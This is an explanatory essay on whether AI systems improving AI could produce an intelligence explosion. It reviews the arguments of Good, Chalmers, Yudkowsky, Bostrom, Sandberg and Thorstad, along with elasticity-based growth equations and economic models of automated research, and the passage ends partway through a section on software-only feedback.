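# Whether AI self-improvement has a strong feedback loop: the models and the evidence for an intelligence explosion

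## What a strong feedback loop means and what would demonstrate one

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized rapid rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from about human level to far beyond it, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. AI systems already help their developers write code and run experiments. The dispute is over whether that help can grow into a process that keeps accelerating without outside help.

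The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

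Good's word "unquestionably" was stronger than his argument supported. The conclusion depends on how hard it is for ultraintelligent machines to design later machines, and on whether each one makes the next easier to design. Yet Good wrote of those later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He gave no equation for this, and in 2010 Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* still noted the lack of models of how an intelligence explosion might occur.

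### Four claims in one argument

Good's reasoning runs together four claims that need separate evidence:

- AI systems contribute to AI research.
- Their contribution makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise be.
- The speed-up sustains itself, so that progress goes on getting faster even if nobody adds researchers or chips.
- The acceleration lasts long enough to carry AI far beyond human ability.

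There is plenty of evidence that AI contributes to AI development, but the share of code it writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI wrote only a few percent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Suppose that writing code takes a fifth of the time on a research project, and that AI cuts this to nothing. The project still takes four fifths as long, so it goes 1.25 times as fast, even though AI writes all the code.

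A real speed-up also doesn't have to last. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a case in which AI progress jumps when AI first takes over the research, then slows down again because the loop is too weak. The usual reason is that researchers find the easy improvements first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Good's "unquestionably" as an example of treating full automation of AI research as enough for an explosion. In the paper's models, diminishing returns can stop the acceleration even with full automation, as can a bottleneck, which is an input that is scarce and hard to replace.

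Real acceleration can also stop far short of superintelligence. Some algorithms have little room for improvement. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, so its efficiency can at most double. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets better and better at tuning algorithms while its other abilities lag.

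Conversely, the arrival of superhuman AI would not by itself show that AI had been driving its own progress. Sandberg describes a model in which machine ability rises at a constant rate and still quickly passes the fairly narrow range of human ability.

### Efficiency, effort and elasticity

A feedback loop exists wherever a system's output is later used to improve that system. Cunningham and colleagues think most technologies arguably meet this broad definition, and Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. When Sandberg defined an intelligence explosion in terms of smarter systems improving themselves, he specified a "strong feedback loop", and it is uncertain whether the loop in AI self-improvement is strong.

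To measure the strength of the feedback loop, most recent models use algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power ("compute") developers need to train an AI model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

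The research effort that goes into finding such improvements includes human researchers' time, the labour of AI systems doing research, and experimental compute, which is the computing power used to test ideas. More efficient AI can supply more research labour from the same chips, which closes the feedback loop.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If a bakery hires 1% more bakers without buying ovens and gets 0.5% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.5. If that elasticity held over larger changes, twice as many bakers would make only about 1.41 times as much bread. Each link in the AI loop has its own elasticity, and the effect of a strong response at one link can be lost if the next link responds weakly.

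Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stop growing. Forethought's rough test is whether doubling the inputs to the loop more than doubles the output. If it does, more than twice as much is available for the next doubling, so it comes sooner.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Write X for the level of whatever is improving, for instance algorithmic efficiency, and dX/dt for the amount by which X rises per year. A very simple model of a loop makes the rise depend on the level already reached:

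dX/dt = X^p

The exponent p measures the strength of the loop. It is an elasticity, meaning that when X is 1% higher, X rises about p% faster. At p = 0 there is no feedback, and X rises by the same amount each year. Between 0 and 1 the feedback is weak, so X rises by more each year but its percentage growth rate falls. At p = 1 the percentage growth rate is constant, which is exponential growth. Above 1 the percentage growth rate rises as X rises, and the solution becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

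Sandberg writes the exponent as φ, while Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as r. Other authors use r for the return to research, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. The two quantities differ, although in the simplest case, where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does.

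Now start three cases at X = 1, so that each begins by growing at one unit a year.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The columns use the formulas (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, e^t for p = 1 and 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5, where t is time in years. The last formula's denominator reaches zero at t = 2.

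With p = 1.5, X reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes about 7.0 months, the second 5.0 and the third 3.5, and infinitely many such intervals add up to 24 months. With p = 1, every doubling takes 8.3 months, while with p = 0.5 the doublings slow down, taking 9.9 months, then 14.1, then 19.9.

The top rows of the table matter most for anyone working from data. After three months the highest and lowest figures are about 3% apart, and distinguishing them would take a very precise measure of AI ability. The curves separate clearly only once X has about doubled, which in the explosive case happens about 17 months before the singularity.

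Researchers can use the equation without believing that X will ever become infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will. Researchers typically expect the model to stop matching reality before then, much as exponential growth in nature often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Sandberg compares the infinity to those in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying but don't discredit it elsewhere. On this reading, the last entry in the table means that something missing from the equation must limit growth before year 2, but it doesn't show how high X will be by then.

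Growth can also be very fast without a singularity. Sandberg discusses the equation dX/dt = X(1 + ln X), where ln is the natural logarithm. From the same start, X = 1, it gives 5.6 after one year and 32.5 after a year and a half, ahead of the p = 1.5 curve both times. It reaches about 595 at year 2 and stays finite at every later date. Ord argues that the standard power-law equation has hidden this class of growth, because in that equation everything faster than exponential ends in a singularity.

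Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which would exclude the example's nearly 600-fold rise in two years. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their looser definition is better for judging evidence, because no observation could confirm an infinite value.

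### A faster pace and a pace that keeps rising

Suppose a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency has been doubling every 12 months, and a new AI tool cuts the next doubling to 6 months, which doubles the rate of progress. How long later doublings take depends on the feedback loop.

If the tool gives a one-time gain, every later doubling also takes 6 months. After two years, efficiency is 16 times its starting level, compared with 4 times without the tool. This is a large benefit, but growth is still exponential, at a higher but constant rate.

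If instead each improvement speeds up the search for the next, the doublings might take 6 months, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5, each three quarters as long as the last. After 18 months the laboratory would have nearly completed its fifth doubling, compared with three from the one-time gain. If good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, the doublings might take 6 months, 8, 10.7 and 14.2, and by the fourth, progress would be slower than before the laboratory had the tool.

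The first six months are identical in all three cases, so a single measurement of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's output, cannot show how strong the loop is, however large the factor. That requires knowing how much uplift grows each time the AI improves. Even a rising pace might not last, because elasticities can change as AI advances, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that suit it and then has to wait for the rest.

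### Looking for the loop in data

Two measures of AI ability recur in this debate. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score for comparing models. Cunningham and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

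The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

Both describe finished models and don't show why one model is better than the last. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the choice of scale. A model series that gains one ECI point every month rises linearly on the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, and on that scale the same series grows exponentially. A claim of "exponential progress" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

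Curve fitting can still detect a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, a type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. This is good evidence that progress sped up but weak evidence for a loop, because one new type of model could raise the pace once, and people could have invented it with little help from AI.

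Growth in outside inputs also makes a strong feedback loop harder to identify. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Inputs growing this fast can keep progress exponential even if the loop alone would die out, and can also accelerate progress for a while. To demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration, an observer would need to see the growth rate keep rising through several generations of AI, after accounting for the added people and chips, and have reason to think that better AI was the cause.

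Researchers can look for a strong loop before the curves separate by measuring its links one at a time. Cunningham and colleagues do this, and derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration from the combined elasticities. They find the link from more capable AI to more research effort the hardest to measure, and have almost no direct evidence for it.

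## The verbal arguments and Sandberg's missing models

Theorists argued about the link from more capable AI to more research long before anyone tried to measure it. Between 2010 and 2014, the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky each gave a more careful version of Good's argument. All three identified the step in the argument that depends on how strong the loop is, but they had only informal grounds for thinking the loop is strong.

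### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- There will be AI before long.
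- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from building what they are capable of building, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

Only the step from AI+ to AI++ needs a feedback loop. Chalmers bases his case for the arrival of AI on the prospect of simulating a human brain on a computer, and on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the step from AI to AI+, he argues that engineers can usually improve a method such as machine learning soon after it first works.

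To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers imagines a chain of machines in which each designs the next. He assumes a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can then design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, the chain reaches it in 49 generations.

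If the thesis fails, the chain may raise intelligence very little. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain followed by gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on. Together, these gains would never raise intelligence more than about 21% above its starting level. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this possibility as an objection. Chalmers replied in a 2012 paper, also titled *The Singularity*, that his definitions require every step to have at least a fixed minimum size. This keeps the argument logically valid, but it doesn't show that real machines could keep taking steps of that size.

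Chalmers supports the thesis with a single comparison. He suggests that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this samples one moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what Turing did, so a more intelligent person can be worse at design.

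Chalmers partly answers the point about design ability. His argument works for any ability that helps a machine build successors with more of it, and he suggests programming as one such ability. But then it is an open question whether scientific or social abilities would rise along with programming. He has no comparable answer to the complaint about relying on one moment in history.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it is compatible with both a century of steady growth and a singularity in four years, because it specifies how much each generation gains but not how long a generation takes. With a fixed generation time of two years, the 49 generations take 98 years and growth is exponential. Chalmers separately considers a "speed explosion", in which each machine also runs twice as fast as its designer. Generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely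 many fit into four years.

### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvested cognition

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the loop as an investment problem. An AI does cognitive work that produces better algorithms or more computing power, which let it do more cognitive work. The question is how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are.

He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its neutron output every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The return, k, is the same in both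 cases, but the generation time differs about 1,200-fold.

A reactor with a constant k grows exponentially, so even a k far above 1 isn't self-sustaining acceleration in the sense of the previous section. The percentage growth rate would keep rising only if k rose or the generation time fell as the AI improved. Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean the reactor as an argument by analogy.

He then describes three scenarios. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain requires exponentially more computing power. An AI that invests w units of work gets back only log(w). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log(w)). With 100 units of work and natural logarithms, the return is 4.61, then 4.65 after reinvestment, and further reinvestment leaves it at about 4.65.

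In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the rate of economic growth. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1, and an AI quickly rewrites its own software or acquires much more hardware.

Only the fizzle has a formula; for the explosion, Yudkowsky appeals to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution apparently didn't need exponentially more effort for each large gain in cognition. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is also evidence about natural selection acting on brains, whereas the strength of the AI loop depends on what research achieves by changing software and chips.

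Yudkowsky left the growth curves as an open problem. He wanted each side to state the returns it believed in, so that past observations could rule some of them out. His k is therefore a placeholder for a growth law and has no measured value.

### Bostrom's optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom came closer to an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

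Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The equation alone rules out almost nothing, because a suitable choice of recalcitrance can fit any history of growth. It becomes a growth law only once we specify how both quantities change as intelligence rises.

Bostrom does specify this. He assumes that doubling a system's intelligence, I, doubles the optimization power it supplies. With constant recalcitrance, this gives exponential growth. To get faster growth, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a more intelligent system is easier to improve. By Thorstad's account, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

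The following version reproduces those figures. People supply a constant effort, the system adds an effort that equals theirs at the start, and R is recalcitrance:

dI/dt = c(1 + I)/R

I starts at 1, and c is 0.0385 per month, the rate at which people alone would double I every 18 months if R fell as 1/I. Changing only the assumption about R gives these results:

| Recalcitrance R | I after 7.5 months | I after 18 months |
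|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 2.0 | infinite |
| Stays at 1 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 1.52 | 2.15 |

All three cases begin at the same speed, so the explosion comes entirely from the assumption that recalcitrance falls.

Bostrom defends that assumption with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Allowing for better software, he supposes that computer systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If so, the effort needed for each unit of capacity fell as capacity rose. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. He cites economists' estimates that the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

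If capacity means hardware, Thorstad's conclusion doesn't follow, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over that period. The last doubling took 18 times as much research as the first but added millions of times as many transistors, so the research needed per transistor fell enormously.

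Thorstad's case therefore depends on his further claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. If every doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, recalcitrance did rise 18-fold. Chalmers had already conceded that his own argument works on some scales of intelligence but fails on others, such as a logarithmic one. Without an agreed scale, "falling recalcitrance" and "proportionate increases" have no definite meaning.

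### Nine meanings and no model of an intelligence explosion

Sandberg's 2010 review shows how little mathematics stood behind these arguments when Chalmers wrote. The usual word for the event was "singularity", and Sandberg found nine meanings of it, which he lettered:

- **A**, accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster.
- **B**, self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
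- **C**, intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- **D**, emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route.
- **E**, prediction horizon: a point beyond which people cannot foresee events.
- **F**, phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation.
- **G**, complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings on a crisis.
- **H**, inflexion point: growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.
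- **I**, infinite progress: a rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time.

Sandberg then reviewed thirteen kinds of model and five kinds of fit to historical data, and labelled each with the meanings it concerns. None of them has the label C, nor does any model in a shorter survey a year later, Sandberg (2011), *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*. Sandberg calls a passage by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge a restatement of Good's intelligence explosion, but Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model.

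The economist Robin Hanson modeled an economy in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. Firms can build machine workers to meet demand, whereas people take years to grow up, so the economy's growth rate rises at least tenfold and output doubles in months. Yudkowsky points out that the model leaves out machines that are smarter than the smartest person or that invent smarter successors. Growth accelerates in the model because there are more workers, not because they think better.

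The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote equations in which knowledge feeds back on itself. He supposed that computer performance rises exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge, X. If people working unaided add one unit of knowledge per period, then computers doing all the work add knowledge at a rate of e^X units per period. Starting from X = 0, people would reach X = 1 after one period, while computers would bring X to infinity in the same time. Moravec came to think the exponential far too optimistic and found that weaker effects also produced singularities. But in each version he assumed the strength of the effect rather than measuring it.

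### Solomonoff's equation

The closest thing to a model of an intelligence explosion in Sandberg's review is from 1985, when the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a community of human and machine computer scientists. His model starts when machines are roughly as good as humans at solving problems. From then on, people can buy more machine researchers and copy the trained ones, which spreads the high cost of training across the copies.

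Let C be the effective size of the community, with the human community at the start counting as 1. The number of people stays constant, R is the rate of spending on AI, and x is computing power per dollar. The model has two equations:

dC/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = AC

In words, spending adds machine researchers at a rate that depends on how cheap computing is, and a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. With C and x both starting at 1, dividing one equation by the other gives x in terms of C. Substituting this into the equation for dC/dt leaves a single growth law:

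dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the C² term dominates. C then grows roughly as in dX/dt = X^p from the previous section with p = 2, so the growth ends in a singularity.

Sandberg sets A at 0.1733, so that computing power per dollar would double every four years if the community stayed at its original size. R = 1 means that a year's spending, at starting prices, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Sandberg's printed dates for the singularity differ slightly from the ones the equation gives:

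| Spending, R | Years to singularity, as printed | Years to singularity, solving the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Cutting the budget to a hundredth delays the singularity less than fivefold, because most of the growth comes from the loop.

The crucial assumption is that A stays constant, which means that a community of a given size improves computing by the same percentage every year, however advanced computing already is. If each doubling of computing power per dollar instead took twice as much research as the one before, the singularity would disappear and growth would become exponential in the long run. With R = 1, the community would be about 11 times its original size after 4.5 years, whereas in Solomonoff's version it becomes infinite.

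If each doubling in computing takes more research than the last but less than twice as much, the singularity still happens, only later. Thorstad cites an 18-fold rise over 43 years in the research needed for each doubling. With a doubling every two years, each one took about 14% more research than the one before, which is far too little to prevent the singularity in this model, where every gain in computing becomes research labour.

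That last condition is generous, because the model's researchers need only computing power to make progress. C can represent smarter machines as well as more machines, but the equations include no rule for how much a smarter machine should count. Solomonoff's growth law therefore describes the amount of research capacity, not intelligence. Sandberg labels the model A, B and I.

### Why the model was missing

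Sandberg's most solid finding from all these models is that even slightly increasing returns (p just above 1 in the simple equation) can produce radical growth. He also concludes that growth would probably become extremely rapid if skilled minds became cheap to copy.

However, "radical" need not mean soon. If X starts at 1 in the simple equation, it reaches infinity after 1/(p − 1) years, so p = 1.01 gives a singularity after 100 years. After the first ten years, X has grown about 38,000-fold, compared with about 22,000-fold under ordinary exponential growth at the same initial rate. When p is only slightly above 1, the equation may stop matching reality long before its faster-than-exponential growth matters.

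Some economists ruled out such growth from the beginning. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen required that knowledge neither become infinite nor start from zero at a finite date, which leaves only p = 1. Sandberg objects that a simplified model need not hold for all time.

Sandberg thought an intelligence explosion might be the hardest event to model, because the modeller would seemingly have to know what superhuman minds are like in general, or else find bounds on their abilities and on how quickly they can improve. Good had run into the same difficulty with his ultraintelligent machines. The models of the 2020s that rely on elasticities set bounds by estimating how progress has responded to research effort so far and assuming that the response will not change too much when machines supply the effort.

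Researchers had fitted accelerating curves to long historical records of population, economic output and lists of great inventions, but Sandberg thought that such data could probably neither support nor challenge an intelligence explosion. Fitting such curves presupposes a large process already under way. A loop that starts only when machines can do AI research would not show up in data from earlier centuries, so past growth, whether smooth or accelerating, would not be evidence for or against it.

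The fits are also fragile. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve in which the human population becomes infinite in 2026, but the population has not followed that curve since 1970. Another author used five data points to calculate that human "mindsteps" would culminate in 2053.

### Hanson and the whole economy

Hanson was also one of Yudkowsky's main opponents. Yudkowsky attributes the "combustion" scenario to him, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, the world is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, which has produced roughly exponential growth. One AI would add little to an economy of more than seven billion people, so AI progress would depend mainly on the economy as a whole. Growth would still become very fast, with output doubling every one to twelve months, but it would speed up gradually.

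Yudkowsky's best reply is that people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers left human neurons as slow as before, while an AI could use its discoveries to enlarge itself, speed itself up and improve its basic algorithms. This difference between the two loops is real, but we can't infer from it how much stronger the AI's loop would be. Hanson's point about a single AI bears more on who would lead an explosion than on whether one would happen, because a large population of AIs spread across many companies could provide the same feedback.

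Hanson argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He reasoned that average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture also develops, so superintelligence would arrive anyway, given enough time. Chalmers replied that 300 years at that rate adds 90 points, which is much smaller than the gap between a person and a mouse.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

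Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence would then accelerate through several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He says this claim needs extraordinary evidence because such growth is rare.

The best reply is that growth has sped up before. Hanson's model of world economic history has three main periods, in which output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Chalmers's argument also requires only a limited run of improvements. These points make the hypothesis less strange, but three periods are a small sample, and the faster growth of the industrial era didn't come from machines designing their successors. Thorstad is right that the burden of proof stays with those who predict an intelligence explosion.

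In his most specific argument, Thorstad cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a given gap in points always corresponds to the same chance of winning. Each additional 100 points therefore multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially improving odds. Computing power is also only one input to chess performance, and Yudkowsky notes that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. Together, these points make the linear rise in chess ratings much weaker evidence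 against exponential growth in intelligence, though neither shows that such growth occurs.

Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He points out that AI researchers would be fishing in the same pond, and that even a slow decline in research productivity compounds over many rounds of improvement.

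But the number of researchers can compound as well. The variations on Solomonoff's model show that a loop can continue despite falling research productivity if each discovery adds enough new research labour. Thorstad acknowledges that some models which predict explosive growth already include falling productivity. His objection works against arguments that ignore it, such as Chalmers's comparison with Turing, but it doesn't settle whether the fall in productivity outweighs the growth in research labour.

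Physical limits are another of his reasons for doubt. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets an upper limit, but he thinks evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to it. If he is right, physical limits would eventually stop an explosion but leave room for one to begin. They could still slow it, since new factories and power supplies take time to build.

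### Bottlenecks and Sandberg's list

Slow steps of this kind are bottlenecks, and Thorstad thinks a single one could slow self-improvement. He notes that even if nine tenths of an algorithm could run arbitrarily fast, the whole algorithm would run only ten times as fast.

Sandberg had raised the same issue on an email list, asking which factor would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, available hardware, bandwidth (how fast data can move) and speed-of-light delays. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered the list point by point in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They assumed a machine that already matches the best human researchers and can understand its own design, and asked whether it could become 100 to 1,000 times as capable.

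They expect governments and companies to invest heavily in such a machine whatever the state of the economy. If it needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies at first, but falling hardware costs would allow more. Neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, so electronic versions could run perhaps a thousand times as fast before bandwidth or the speed of light became a serious limit. If the software proved too complex to improve, the machine could develop faster hardware instead.

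Their answer on experiments is that companies complain about how scarce and expensive researchers are, not about how long experiments take. They think it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had reached the limits of both talent and experimental speed at the same time, so they expect additional researchers to find faster ways to run experiments.

This is a good argument for some speed-up, but Sandberg had asked how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and Loosemore and Goertzel would count even a century-long climb to 1,000 times human ability as an explosion. Their answers also depend on one another, because they rely on faster hardware to get around difficult software, and developing new hardware takes physical experiments that may be slow. Doubling the number of researchers might well uncover faster methods, but a thousand times as many researchers couldn't necessarily run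 experiments a thousand times as fast. Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledge this when they suggest that a thousand years of science might arrive in one year, provided that experiments do not become a significant limit.

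## Economic models of the loop

Loosemore and Goertzel had no way to calculate how much faster science would advance with a thousand times as many researchers. Economists already had an equation relating research effort to progress, and since 2017 they and AI forecasters have adapted it to model research done by machines.

### Jones's equation for new ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain economic growth, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. If the exponents are constant, then:

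dA/dt = L^λ × A^φ

The exponent λ is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to labour. It is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past improvements affect the search for new ones. If φ is between 0 and 1, past improvements help researchers add more to A each year, but each 1% gain takes more work than the last.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^(1−φ). Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0.5. Once A has quadrupled, the same researchers improve it at half the old percentage rate, so a laboratory needs twice as many of them to keep up the pace. Efficiency therefore doubles twice for each doubling of research labour, and the return to research, r, is 2. In general:

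r = λ / (1 − φ)

With a fixed number of researchers, growth accelerates only if φ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and also below 1 in studies of software and AI algorithms. Percentage growth would therefore slow over time with a constant human workforce, so an explosion requires AI itself to supply research labour.

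### Automating research task by task

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) adds automation to this equation. It divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest one limits research output. The paper concentrates on this case because, above 1, research doesn't need people, and growth explodes as machines accumulate, even without further automation.

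Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and machines can do their share of the tasks in unlimited amounts. If machines take over half the tasks, people move to the other half, and research goes at most 4 times as fast. The limit is 100 times as fast if machines take over 90% of the tasks, and 10,000 times at 99%. If automation stops at any of these points and φ is below 1, the growth rate eventually falls back to its old level because improvements get harder to find. Efficiency still stays higher than it would have been without the automation.

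Machines could also take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. A fixed number of people would then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which would have the same effect as a growing workforce. The growth rate would rise but settle at a constant level, even as the automated share approached 100%.

Complete automation changes the result. Let K be the stock of machines, which now do all the research:

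dA/dt = K × A^φ

The economy builds capital (K) by investing part of its output, and output rises with the level of technology (A). Aghion and colleagues show that under full automation, A becomes infinite in finite time if φ, which measures how much existing technology helps further research, is above 0. With a fixed human workforce, φ must exceed 1. Full automation therefore permits an explosion even when each percentage gain in technology is harder to find than the last.

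The last few human tasks therefore seem to determine whether growth continues at a constant rate or reaches a singularity. The difference may matter less in practice, because people living through a 10,000-fold increase in research speed might not be able to tell it from an explosion for a long time.

An explosion is also possible without full automation if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. For example, if machines do half the tasks in both research and goods production, and φ is 0.5, growth explodes if 1% more knowledge raises output by more than 0.5%. Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one. The condition still stands, but it assumes that people never become a strict bottleneck, however few they are compared with the machines.

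Automating only the production of goods gives a milder result. If technology keeps improving at a constant rate, the growth rate of output rises exponentially, but output remains finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion and a finite-time singularity a "Type II" explosion.

They also give reasons why neither might happen. First, growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They estimate that computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Second, if machines do one step of each innovation and people do the next, faster machines cause newer products to replace each innovation sooner. Companies then earn less from the human step and invest less in it, which can slow growth.

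They distinguish two burdens on research. Easy discoveries run out, as Thorstad also stresses, and people have to spend longer learning what earlier generations discovered. An AI that could absorb far more of that knowledge than a person can might escape the second burden. To the extent that the second burden explains past slowdowns, values of φ estimated from human research are too low for AI.

### Eth and Davidson's software loop

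In Aghion and colleagues' model, an explosion needs a growing stock of machines. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI replaced all human researchers while the stock of chips stayed fixed, so that progress came only from better software.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version, in which better algorithms only let the same chips run more AI researchers. Research labour is therefore proportional to efficiency, and replacing L with A in Jones's equation gives:

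dA/dt = A^λ × A^φ = A^(λ + φ)

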